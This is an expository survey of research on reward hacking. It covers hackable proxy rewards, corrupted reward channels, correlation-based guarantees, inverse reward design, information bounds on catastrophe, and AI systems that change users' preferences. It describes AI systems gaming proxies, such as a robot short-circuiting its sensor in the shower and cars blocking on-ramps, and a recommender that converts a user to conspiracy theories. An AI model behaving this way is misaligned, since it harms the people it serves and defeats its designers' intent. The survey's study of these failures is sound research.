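A developer might settle for a policy that has a higher average reward than the reference policy under every reward in the set. Such a policy can exist even when the rewards are a hackable pair, such as 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3 for the bottom, middle and top responses. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the bottom response to the top one raises the average reward by 0.2 under the first reward and 0.3 under the second. Always giving the top response is the best policy under both.

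Taking probability from the middle response is riskier. If 40% of it goes to the top response and 60% to the bottom one, each unit moved raises expected reward by 0.2 when the rewards are 0, 1, 3 but lowers it by 0.2 when they are 0, 1, 2. The change raises expected reward in both cases only if more than half of the probability goes to the top response.

If the reference policy gives every response some chance, then for any two non-trivial rewards, some policy beats it under both, unless the rewards rank all policies in exactly opposite orders. With three or more rewards, there may be no such policy even if no two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose there are three possible responses, and each of three raters gives 1 point to a different response and 0 to the others. The three average rewards always add up to 1, so no policy can raise all of them. For any finite set of rewards,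 some policy beats the reference policy under all of them unless some weighted average of the rewards is trivial.

### How plausible sets arise

Even unlimited data can leave several rewards in the set. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues treat a source of evidence as a function f that turns a reward R into data, so the plausible set contains every reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R). They write what the developer wants to compute from the reward as another function, g. Despite the ambiguity, the data are sufficient for computing g(R) if f(R′) = f(R) always implies g(R′) = g(R).

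Suppose the data are a noise-free ranking of the three responses, which fits the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3 and 0, 2, 4 equally well. This ambiguity is harmless if the developer only wants the best policy, because always giving the top response is optimal under all three rewards. But a developer who wants a ranking of all policies needs to know which reward is right, because 0, 1, 3 ranks some policies differently from the other two. The choice also matters for training with a KL penalty, even between 0, 1, 2 and 0, 2, 4, which rank all policies the same way. With τ = 1 and the same reference policy as before, the optimized policy gives the top response 67% of the time under 0, 1, 2 and 87% under 0, 2, 4.

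Ambiguity about an agent's reward can be harmless in one environment but become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an agent uses a search tool that fails half the time. One reward gives 2 points for a successful search and 0 for a failed one, while another gives 1 point either way. A search is worth 1 point on average under both, so an expert's behaviour in this environment can't distinguish them. If an upgrade makes the tool succeed 90% of the time, a search is worth 1.8 points on average under the first reward and still 1 under the second. Researchers often add assumptions until only one reward fits the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prefer to describe the whole set of rewards that fit, so that a developer can check whether the ambiguity matters for a particular use.

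A developer can also build the set by measuring a reward model's average error on fresh responses from the reference policy and keeping every reward function within that error of the model. This set barely constrains the rewards of rare responses, because a proxy can have a low average error and still badly overrate a few of them, as in the earlier toy model of Goodhart's law.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that receive a distorted reward. In each state, a corruption function turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

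Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.7 per step for baking cakes. These readings may be correct, but if any corruption is possible, each true reward may instead be 1 minus the reading, which makes the shower worth 0 and baking 0.3. Over ten steps, the shower earns 10 points if the readings are correct and 0 if they are reversed, while baking earns 7 or 3. If the robot spends all ten steps on one activity, it earns 3 points less than the other activity would have in one of the two cases. Splitting its time equally limits this loss to 1.5 in both cases, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

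Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this example. If every true reward and every corruption function is possible, every policy has a worst-case loss at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each reward with its reverse, much as Armstrong and Mindermann do for human behaviour.

A useful guarantee therefore needs a limit on the corruption. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true rewards always differ by at most a small amount, but their examples violate this, since the shower has a low true reward and the highest observed reward. They instead assume that the rewards in some states are known to be correct and that at most q of the other states are corrupt.

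If only a limited number of states can be corrupt, choosing at random among states with high observed rewards can be safer than choosing the highest. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards of at least 0.9 and at most five of them are corrupt. A robot that picks one of the 100 at random earns at least 0.855 on average, whichever five are corrupt. A robot that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may earn nothing, because that state may be corrupt. For a chatbot, the equivalent assumption would be a limit on how many high-scoring answers could have fooled the raters.

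### Correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers pick a proxy because it tracks their goal across the behaviour they have in mind, which the reference policy represents. Their definition rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on responses drawn from the reference policy. The average product of the rescaled rewards on those responses is their correlation, r, and a reward counts as a proxy only if r is positive. This excludes rewards like −R, since optimizing −R would lower the true reward but nobody would call it a proxy.

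Here, a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximizes proxy reward gets less true reward than the reference policy. This condition is much harder to meet than the one in Theorem 1. For example, the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3 have a correlation of 0.98 under the uniform reference policy. They are hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues but not in this one, because the best policy under the proxy is also the best under the true reward.

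In one of their experiments, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy reward is average speed. Higher speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the autonomous cars drive as people do. When optimized for speed, the cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic can move freely, and the true cost rises about 25-fold.

Low error on the reference policy's responses guarantees a high correlation. *Correlated Proxies* proves that if the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of R, then r is at least 1 − ε. The stronger bound r ≥ √(1 − ε) also holds, because no rescaling of a proxy can bring its error below a fraction 1 − r² of that variance. An error of 36% of the variance therefore implies that r is at least 0.8.

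### A guaranteed gain

The main theorem of *Correlated Proxies* applies to any policy that gives only responses the reference policy sometimes gives:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and are in standard deviations of their respective rewards. χ² is the chi-squared divergence from that policy. The proof has three steps.

1. Let T be the rescaled true reward and P the rescaled proxy. On the reference policy's responses, P − rT has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
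2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The new average of P − rT is therefore at most √((1 − r²) × χ²).
3. That average is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem.

A weaker correlation lowers the bound despite the factor 1/r, because a given divergence limits how large the proxy gain can be. The bound is at most 0.5 × √χ² when r is 0.8, and 0.21 × √χ² when r is 0.4.

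Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work directly with the plausible set of all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. For each policy they find the least favourable reward in the set, then choose the policy that does best under its own least favourable reward. This is a max-min problem. The least favourable reward follows the proxy as far as the correlation requires, and otherwise gives low scores to whatever responses the new policy has made more common. With the true reward also rescaled to standard deviation 1, this gives

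true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

This bound is exact, because some reward in the set attains it. The table shows both bounds for r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1. That gain requires a divergence of at least 1.

| Chi-squared divergence | Bound in *Correlated Proxies* | Max-min bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
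| 5 | −0.43 | −0.40 |

Both bounds reach zero when χ² equals the squared proxy gain divided by 1 − r². They therefore identify the same policies as certain to beat the reference policy, and differ only in the size of the guaranteed gain.

The sign change follows from the angles between the proxy, the true reward and the change in policy. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37° between the proxy and the true reward. The cosine of the angle between the proxy and the change in policy is the proxy gain divided by √χ², so that angle is 27° at a divergence of 1.25 and 63° at 5. In the worst case the two angles add up to 63° at the smaller divergence and 100° at the larger, and the true reward falls once the total exceeds 90°.

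Best-of-n sampling illustrates how much optimization such a guarantee allows. If the proxy scores are normally distributed and each response is individually rare, best-of-4 has a proxy gain of 1.03 and a divergence of 1.29, close to the second row of the table. With r = 0.8, the guarantee holds up to about n = 20. At n = 1,000, the guarantee requires a correlation above 0.989. A policy past these limits may still do well on the true reward, but the correlation alone no longer ensures it.

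### When the bound is too pessimistic

For every r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never above zero. The case for r = 0.5 has two prompts. One appears two thirds of the time and has a good and a bad answer, which the reference policy gives equally often. The good answer has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, and the bad answer has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. The other prompt has a single possible answer, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. Always giving the good answer raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the two bounds are −0.60 and −0.41.

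The proxy here is equivalent to R. The correlation r is low only because of how the proxy scores the second prompt, where the policy has no choice to make. Bradley–Terry comparisons leave a constant for each prompt undetermined, so a reward model's r depends partly on arbitrary numbers. Subtracting each prompt's average score from both rewards removes these constants. In this example, r then becomes 1 and both bounds equal the actual gain of 0.82.

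For agents, the divergence must compare occupancy measures. RLHF normally penalizes changes in the probabilities of individual actions. The two penalties are the same for a single chatbot reply, but over many steps, small changes in each action can lead an agent into new states. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies trained with such penalties had true rewards of about −73,400 and −74,800, compared with −72,600 for the reference policy. A policy trained with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures had a true reward of −47,600.

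### The max-min method in practice

Liu and colleagues tested their max-min method in five environments, including traffic control and an RLHF experiment with a gold reward model. It achieved a higher true reward than the reference policy in all five, while the chi-squared method of *Correlated Proxies* did so in four. In the RLHF experiment, the gold score was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.32 for the max-min policy and 16.51 for the chi-squared policy. The max-min policy scored lower than the chi-squared policy on the gold reward because it also had to do well under other possible true rewards.

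The measured worst cases were −268 standard deviations in traffic control, −63 in a pandemic simulation, −1.7 in insulin dosing and −1.4 in a small tomato-watering game. The chi-squared method did far worse in traffic control, at about −51,000 for the same r. All of these are below the reference policy's worst case, which is exactly 0 because every reward in the set has the same average under it. Training therefore did not find the policy that solves the max-min problem, and the gains in true reward were not guaranteed.

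To make the method less pessimistic, Liu and colleagues also tried limiting the set of plausible rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. In the pandemic simulation, this raised the true reward from −11.0 to −9.9, compared with −12.0 for the reference policy. This version's advantage shrank when the evaluation used features it had not seen in training. They did not use it for RLHF, where the only feature was the reward model's score and nobody has a list of features that adds up to the quality of a text.

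### Choosing r without knowing R

Both bounds require r, which no one can calculate without samples of the true reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor the one in *Correlated Proxies* offers a principled way to choose r. In their experiments, they tried several values and kept the one that produced the policy with the best worst case. This tends to favour optimistically high values, because raising the assumed r improves the worst case of any policy with a positive proxy gain.

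They suggest three other approaches. When a developer has no information about r, they recommend starting with a moderate value. In the traffic and tomato environments, training with r at 0.3 or 0.4 gave better worst-case results across a range of true correlations than training with very low or very high values. These results come from only two simulated environments, so they are weak evidence about language models.

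Another idea is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all values of r, where regret is the gap between the policy's worst case and the best achievable for that r. They leave this for future work.

The most direct approach is to collect labels, such as expert verdicts, for responses from the reference policy and calculate the correlation. If 100 labels give a correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end reduces the max-min bound at a divergence of 1.25 from 0.50 to 0.37.

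That interval assumes roughly normal data, and rare disasters violate the assumption. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's answers is catastrophic, with a true reward 1,000 standard deviations below average. Such answers would double the variance of R and lower the actual correlation from 0.8 to about 0.57, but a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none of them. Labeling also brings back the question of which R to choose, because a correlation with expert verdicts supports a guarantee only about expert verdicts.

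### Responses the reference policy never gives

The correlation places no limit on the reward of a response that the reference policy never gives, so that reward can be arbitrarily low within the plausible set. Both theorems exclude policies that give such responses. This exclusion rarely applies to language models, which give almost any text some tiny probability, but the χ² divergence nearly rules out policies that make very rare responses much more common. Raising a response from one in a trillion to 1% of the output adds 100 million to χ². With r = 0.8, the bound in *Correlated Proxies* then subtracts about 7,500 standard deviations from the guaranteed gain.

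Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan treat this freedom as an advantage of their definition. A proxy can be badly wrong about behaviour nobody had in mind and still count as good, and the penalty keeps the policy away from that behaviour. However, the penalty also blocks good responses that the reference policy never gives. Laidlaw et al. note that if the policy can improve only through such responses, the bound can't show any improvement.

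In practice, the penalty doesn't always keep policies away from situations the reference policy never reached. For agents, a separate network has to estimate the ratio between the new and old occupancy measures. Liu and colleagues found that this happened because earlier training had left the network too inaccurate. Training it longer reduced the problem, though they doubt it can detect rare events reliably.

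The worst-case scores exclude unfamiliar situations, whose frequency is reported separately. With a lower bound on the reward, a developer could include them. In the tomato game, the chi-squared policy spent 0.15% of its time in unfamiliar situations and the max-min policy spent 0.001%. If the bound were −1,000 standard deviations, the chi-squared policy could lose 1.5 standard deviations from those situations and the max-min policy only 0.01.

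New evidence can also narrow the set of possible true rewards in the situations the optimized policy reaches. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses cases where the reference policy is poor, so staying close to it has little value. The method trains a policy on the proxy, asks people to compare its behaviour with the reference policy's, and uses their answers to learn a correction to the proxy. It then repeats these steps with the corrected proxy.

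When people prefer the behaviour that the proxy scored lower, their choice does not show whether the proxy overrated one behaviour or underrated the other. Since most known cases of hacking involve a proxy that gave too much reward, the method mainly lowers the reward of the behaviour people rejected. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from simulated raters who followed the Bradley–Terry model with a known true reward. If real raters consistently preferred a hacked behaviour, the method would not correct the error.

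## A probability distribution over true rewards

A worst-case guarantee gives a far-fetched reward in the plausible set as much influence as a likely one. The alternative is to give each candidate reward a probability, which makes the true reward R a random variable. A developer can then ask how well a policy does on average over the possible values of R.

The simplest way to use a distribution over true rewards is to rank policies by expected true reward, which is equivalent to using a single reward. Average reward is linear in the reward function, so a policy's expected true reward equals its average reward under the mean of the candidate rewards. If the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3 for the bottom, middle and top responses are equally likely, expected true reward ranks policies as the reward 0, 1, 2.5 does. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to that mean reward, so almost every proxy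 is hackable with respect to it.

The mean also depends on the scale of each candidate. The rewards 0, 1, 3 and 0, 10, 30 rank all policies the same way, but using the larger version in the mixture changes the mean to 0, 5.5, 16, which is nearly a multiple of 0, 1, 3. The candidates in a distribution over rewards therefore need a common scale, which preferences do not determine.

### A written reward as evidence

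*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the reward she intended. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and writes a reward to match. She never considers lava, so her reward does not penalize it, and a robot that maximizes that reward drives straight through the lava.

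They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(proxy | R) is proportional to exp(β × average true reward from optimizing the proxy in the training environment)

The parameter β measures how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then combines the formula with a prior, the probability of each candidate R before anyone saw the proxy, to give the probability of each R given the proxy.

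Suppose Alice can write a proxy that favours avoiding grass or one that favours crossing it. On her training map, the robot crosses no grass under the avoiding proxy and two patches under the crossing proxy. If each patch is really worth −1, these routes earn 0 and −2, so at β = 1 she writes the avoiding proxy 88% of the time. If each patch is worth +1, she writes it only 12% of the time. With equal priors, seeing the avoiding proxy makes it 88% likely that grass is bad. The map contains no lava, so her choice doesn't depend on what lava is worth, and the probabilities for lava don't change from the prior.

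If the prior makes lava equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, its expected reward is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will cross lava whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample rewards from the distribution and have the robot plan, at each step, for the worst reward in the sample. This keeps the robot out of the lava, but they acknowledge that it would also keep the robot away from an unexpected pot of gold.

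Planning for the worst reward requires a reference point. If the robot measures every option relative to one action, it will always choose that action unless an alternative is better under every sampled reward. Of the reference points tested, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best.

In simulated grids where 5% of the test map was lava, the robot that made this inference entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had only raw numerical readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier had already sorted the readings into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake some lava for the target. Inference became harder for the other robot, which had to find a weighted sum of the raw readings that matched behaviour planned on the sorted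 terrain, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

The rewards in these experiments were weighted sums of features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method will fail unless the prior assigns some probability to a reward close to R. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), points out that the candidates for R can include rewards that a designer is unable to write. Both the formula and the experiments treat the designer's errors as random, not as a consistent bias.

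In RLHF, a reward model's scores for text unlike its training data are comparable to the weight on lava. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score before best-of-n sampling picks a response. With a multiplier of 1, a response that scores 3 with an uncertainty of 2 loses to one that scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) builds uncertainty into a Bradley–Terry reward model by making its hidden features random variables, and reports much less overoptimization.

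Both methods address uncertainty about what raters would choose. If confident prose misleads every rater, more comparisons only narrow the distribution around a reward that favours confident prose.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

A distribution over R also lets us measure how much a proxy reveals about R. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use this measure to argue that a very capable agent needs a proxy containing an impractical amount of information. In their model, R and the environment are both random. R is a consequentialist objective, meaning that it scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. The agent learns the environment exactly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

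The mutual information I(R; proxy) is the number of bits by which seeing the proxy reduces uncertainty about R. It sets a minimum on how much information the designer must supply. Suppose she sends a message of k binary digits, and the proxy depends on R only through that message. The message has 2ᵏ possible values, so it contains at most k bits of information, and the proxy cannot contain more information about R than the message does. Hence k ≥ I(R; proxy). If the length of the message can vary with R, the bound on its average length is slightly lower, about 989 digits for 1,000 bits of mutual information.

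In RLHF, a choice between two answers is one binary digit. If developers pick the pairs without regard to the true reward R, 300,000 comparisons can give at most 300,000 bits of information about R.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance:

- An uninformed policy contains no information about R or the environment. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected true reward of any such policy is the contemporary value.
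- An uninformed reward also contains no information about either, but a capable agent optimizes it. A superintelligent robot maximizing the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world to produce some arbitrary camera image. The best expected true reward obtainable this way is the primordial value.

The analysis assumes that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

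Their main theorem makes three assumptions. The rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, the set of results the agent can bring about is independent of R, and the proxy contains information about the environment only through R. If the agent's expected true reward is at or above the threshold, then

I(R; proxy) ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(threshold ‖ primordial value + half its standard deviation)

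Attainability is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The KL term compares two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two numbers shown.

A simplified version of the proof explains the division by attainability. Suppose each outcome is safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), one in a thousand outcomes is safe, and the agent can reach only one in a million outcomes.

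1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach exactly one group, and the designer does not know which.
2. The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. For it to be safe half the time, the top-scoring outcomes must be safe in half of the groups on average, when chance alone would give 0.1%.
3. Achieving this takes about 4 bits per group. The groups are independent, so the requirements add up to about 4 million bits, or at least 4 million comparisons.

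The designer is in effect writing a contingency plan, with a safe choice for every situation the agent might face. For a coding agent, an outcome is the full record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the plan might need to include millions or billions of them. The size of the bound depends entirely on these rough guesses.

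They state that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but the bound is weak for a reward model that scores a single chatbot reply. The model can write any reply, so attainability is 1 and the million-fold factor disappears. Under the theorem's assumptions, a random reply is as good on average as the reply that maximizes a random reward, so the gap between the two values that defines catastrophe disappears too. If an outcome includes the user's prompt, the factor is roughly the number of prompts, because the proxy must identify a good reply to each one separately. Real reward models generalize across prompts, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out.

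Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share one reward. Attainability is then the chance of reaching any outcome in the group. They argue that the factor stays large because similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach, which is plausible for narrow groups. But if a group is as broad as "the power grid keeps running", an agent can reach it in nearly every environment, so the factor is close to 1.

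Pretraining also complicates the count of bits. A reward model starts as a language model trained on vast amounts of text about what people value, so raters don't have to supply every bit. The same text also describes the world, which makes it less plausible that the proxy contains information about the environment only through R.

### A suitable limit on capability

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can be useful to a limited agent, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best uninformed policies, choose among them uniformly at random, and then maximize

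λ × expected proxy reward − KL(new distribution over policies ‖ original distribution)

Here λ corresponds to 1/τ in RLHF. If there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true reward, then for any limit on mutual information, however small, some proxy within the limit achieves more than the contemporary value at some λ above zero.

The proof uses a small multiple of R plus independent noise as the proxy. At λ = 0, the expected true reward rises with λ at a rate proportional to the variance in true reward among the starting policies, which is positive. For example, suppose there are two policies whose true rewards are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the proxy is 0.1 × R plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy contains less than 0.004 bits of information about R, yet optimizing it at λ = 1 raises the expected true reward from 0.5 to about 0.509.

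The theorem guarantees a gain only for a suitable proxy, which may not be the one a developer has, and it gives no method for finding λ. It does explain how the same proxy can help a limited agent but mislead a capable one. Limiting capability also limits the benefit, so the paper suggests letting the designer keep correcting the proxy as the agent acts. Its bound does not cover that case, because it assumes the proxy is fixed in advance.

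### Yardsticks for catastrophe

Proving that a bad proxy exists does not require a prior. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a proxy that can disagree with human values on a limited share of possible states. If no state is perfect by human standards, then some proxy that disagrees on just one state leads to the worst state when optimized. In their railway example, a proxy scores three of four switch settings correctly and gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. The theorem does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

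Cross and colleagues use "catastrophic" without a qualifier only for the worst case. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this describes a malicious agent, whereas people usually worry about an agent that causes harm while pursuing something unrelated. Comparing performance with the best case has a different drawback, since a policy can fall short of the best and still do a great deal of good.

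They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a course of events that is independent of R and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program describes. Performance is η-catastrophic if it is at most

η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

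A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, so its η is tiny. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that makes the present better than an arbitrary state of the world.

In the example, the world is a position on a 48 × 48 grid, with one desirable and one undesirable location, both placed at random. People have already moved the position near the desirable location and would keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from further progress. The orthogonal value is 0, because an unrelated path is as likely to pass near one location as the other. An agent that achieves 3.9 has therefore undone half of the benefit.

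Their richer example is Minecraft, where a player builds a city out of blocks. Choosing every block at random takes only 12 symbols of Python, not counting the fixed opening and closing code, and almost never produces a city. They consider it very unlikely that any program this short could describe a city the player loves or one the player hates. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. A specially designed language could give the ideal city the shortest description, but they regard such languages as pathological.

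These definitions replace the ones in their earlier paper. The primordial value depended on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which is hard to know. The theorem largely carries over, because under its assumptions the primordial value and the orthogonal value both equal the expected reward of an arbitrary outcome.

### Could a person write R down?

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* has its own prior. Marklund and colleagues instead use the prior of the designer or a third party. The agent's own prior would be part of the design under evaluation, and judging the agent by its own beliefs would make little sense.

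They argue that a designer who presumably knows what she wants can still have specification uncertainty about R, because she has not had the time to write it out in full. She may recognize a good condolence letter when she reads one but not know which program would score such letters as she does. Similarly, someone who has not calculated the thousandth digit of π can reasonably give each digit a 10% chance, although the answer is already settled.

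The comparison with π works only if R is also fixed, and Marklund and colleagues openly assume that it is. They write that, given enough time, a person "can, in principle, specify their own preferences". Their model has finitely many states, so a person could list a reward for each in a long enough table without any programming skill. But this assumes that the person has a definite answer for every entry.

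Some evidence suggests that people often lack stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM data in which the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference and that 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions do not apply to ratings in general, and they accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Quick ratings are also weak evidence of what someone would conclude after a year of thought.

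*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences through interaction, which poses a harder problem. If so, writing out the table would help create its entries, and two equally careful attempts could produce different tables, just as the order of arguments can change an ideal rater's verdict.

The probabilities mean something different when a person has no settled preference. Suppose a patient using a chatbot is equally likely to value a blunt answer at 2 and a gentle one at 1, or the reverse. Either answer is worth 1.5 on average, and asking first is worth 2, because the chatbot can then give the right one. If the patient has no settled preference, they may still reply when asked, but the extra 0.5 no longer measures the value of learning what they prefer. Giving each reward a weight of one half is then a decision about how to treat the patient, not an estimate.

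The bound on information still holds mathematically when R is defined as whatever the designer would write after some fixed procedure, such as a month of work with a particular set of advisers, as long as the independence assumptions hold. They may not hold if the result of the procedure depends on the world the agent acts in, or on the agent itself. This definition also makes it misleading to picture the designer as holding millions of bits that she has yet to hand over. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes preference rankings as records of what a person clicked in a specific context. More rankings help to meet the bound only to the extent that these clicks are evidence about the R that the procedure would produce.

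Judgments about catastrophe are more robust than fine rankings. A Minecraft player who could end up wanting either of two cities will prefer both to random blocks, and a power utility's managers can tell that a blackout is worse than normal service without a complete reward function. If such comparisons come out the same under every reward table a person might write, the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value under all of those tables.

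### How much depends on the prior

In the simplified version of the information theorem, one outcome in a thousand is safe, and being safe half the time requires about 4 million bits of information. The same calculation gives about 29,000 bits if 40% of outcomes are safe, and zero if half are. The conclusion that no designer could supply enough information depends on a prior in which almost everything a capable agent might bring about is worthless. That may be true of the ways an agent could rearrange the world, but nobody has measured it.

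The grid example's conclusion also follows from its prior, which assumes that the starting position is near the desirable location and that people move towards it. Marklund and colleagues note that the baseline value would be negative if the position started near the undesirable location and people tended to make things worse.

All these values are also averages over R. A proxy can do well on average over the designer's prior and still be disastrous for the reward she would eventually have written down, and two designers with different priors can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. More comparisons bring their estimates closer together for the kinds of outcome that raters have compared, but the estimates stay as far apart as the priors were for outcomes that nobody thought to include, such as Alice's lava.

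## User preferences that change

Even if a designer writes out her reward in full, as Marklund and colleagues imagine, she has to assume that it will not change. But people's preferences change, and a system that talks to someone every day can contribute to the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* whether a system should satisfy the person's past, present or future preferences.

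In the main example, Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. By his original preferences, the system should never show him such content, even after he has come to like it, while by his new preferences it always should.

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward Markov decision process replaces that reward function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs or mood. The system's actions can change θ along with the rest of the state.

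Each step can be evaluated under any θ, so the model alone does not determine which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ that the system could bring about. In that case, someone has to choose how to score a whole history.

One analysis defines the reward function for a person in state θ as whatever the best available method would learn from the person in that state. Acquiring a false belief or eating breakfast can therefore count as a change of reward. The paper calls this definition debatable, but expresses doubt that anyone can reliably separate preferences from everything else that affects people's judgments, or that a single true reward exists behind all of a person's changing states.

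### A two-step example

Suppose a system shows a user two items in a row, each of type N or type X. At first, N is worth 2 to her and X is worth 1. After she sees an X, X is worth 4 to her and N is worth 0. Seeing an N doesn't change her preferences.

| Plan | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences at the time of viewing | Scored by preferences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 4 | 4 | 4 |
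| N, X | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| X, N | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| X, X | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Her initial preferences favour showing N twice. The other two ways of scoring favour showing X twice, which she would have objected to at the start.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the objective. Several refer to what would happen if the system did nothing, which in the example means showing N twice.

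| Notion | How it evaluates the system | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preferences at that step | X, X |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences at the end | X, X |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences at the start | N, N |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had if the system did nothing | N, N |
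| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the person's preferences to develop naturally | N, N |
| Myopic reward | Only the immediate reward at each step | N, N |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | At least as good as doing nothing under every reachable set of preferences, with no further improvement possible for one set without loss to another | N, N |

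Real-time reward seems reasonable because it evaluates each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. Recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow this approach. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so converting him raises the total reward if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple processes with one irreversible change of preferences. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the planning horizon is long enough. In the two-step example, the average per item is 4 after the change and 2 without it.

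Final reward gives the system even more freedom to change a person's preferences, because it ignores their earlier objections. Under this notion, converting Bob is worthwhile even if the interaction lasts only one step. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar, since raters judge a response after reading it.

Initial reward would protect Bob from conspiracy theories if he started out disliking them. If he started out believing them, the system would keep showing them to him and would pull him back if he lost interest. Optimizing initial reward can also cause people to lose the preferences it is based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Judged by his initial preferences, the system should encourage him to become a poet and keep him writing, however unhappy he is.

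Natural shifts reward avoids freezing a person's preferences, but it has the same problem with the poet, who would keep his ambition if the system did nothing. It also doesn't reward helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, which is too strict for a tutor or a therapy chatbot meant to change people. It permits only inaction in most of the paper's examples.

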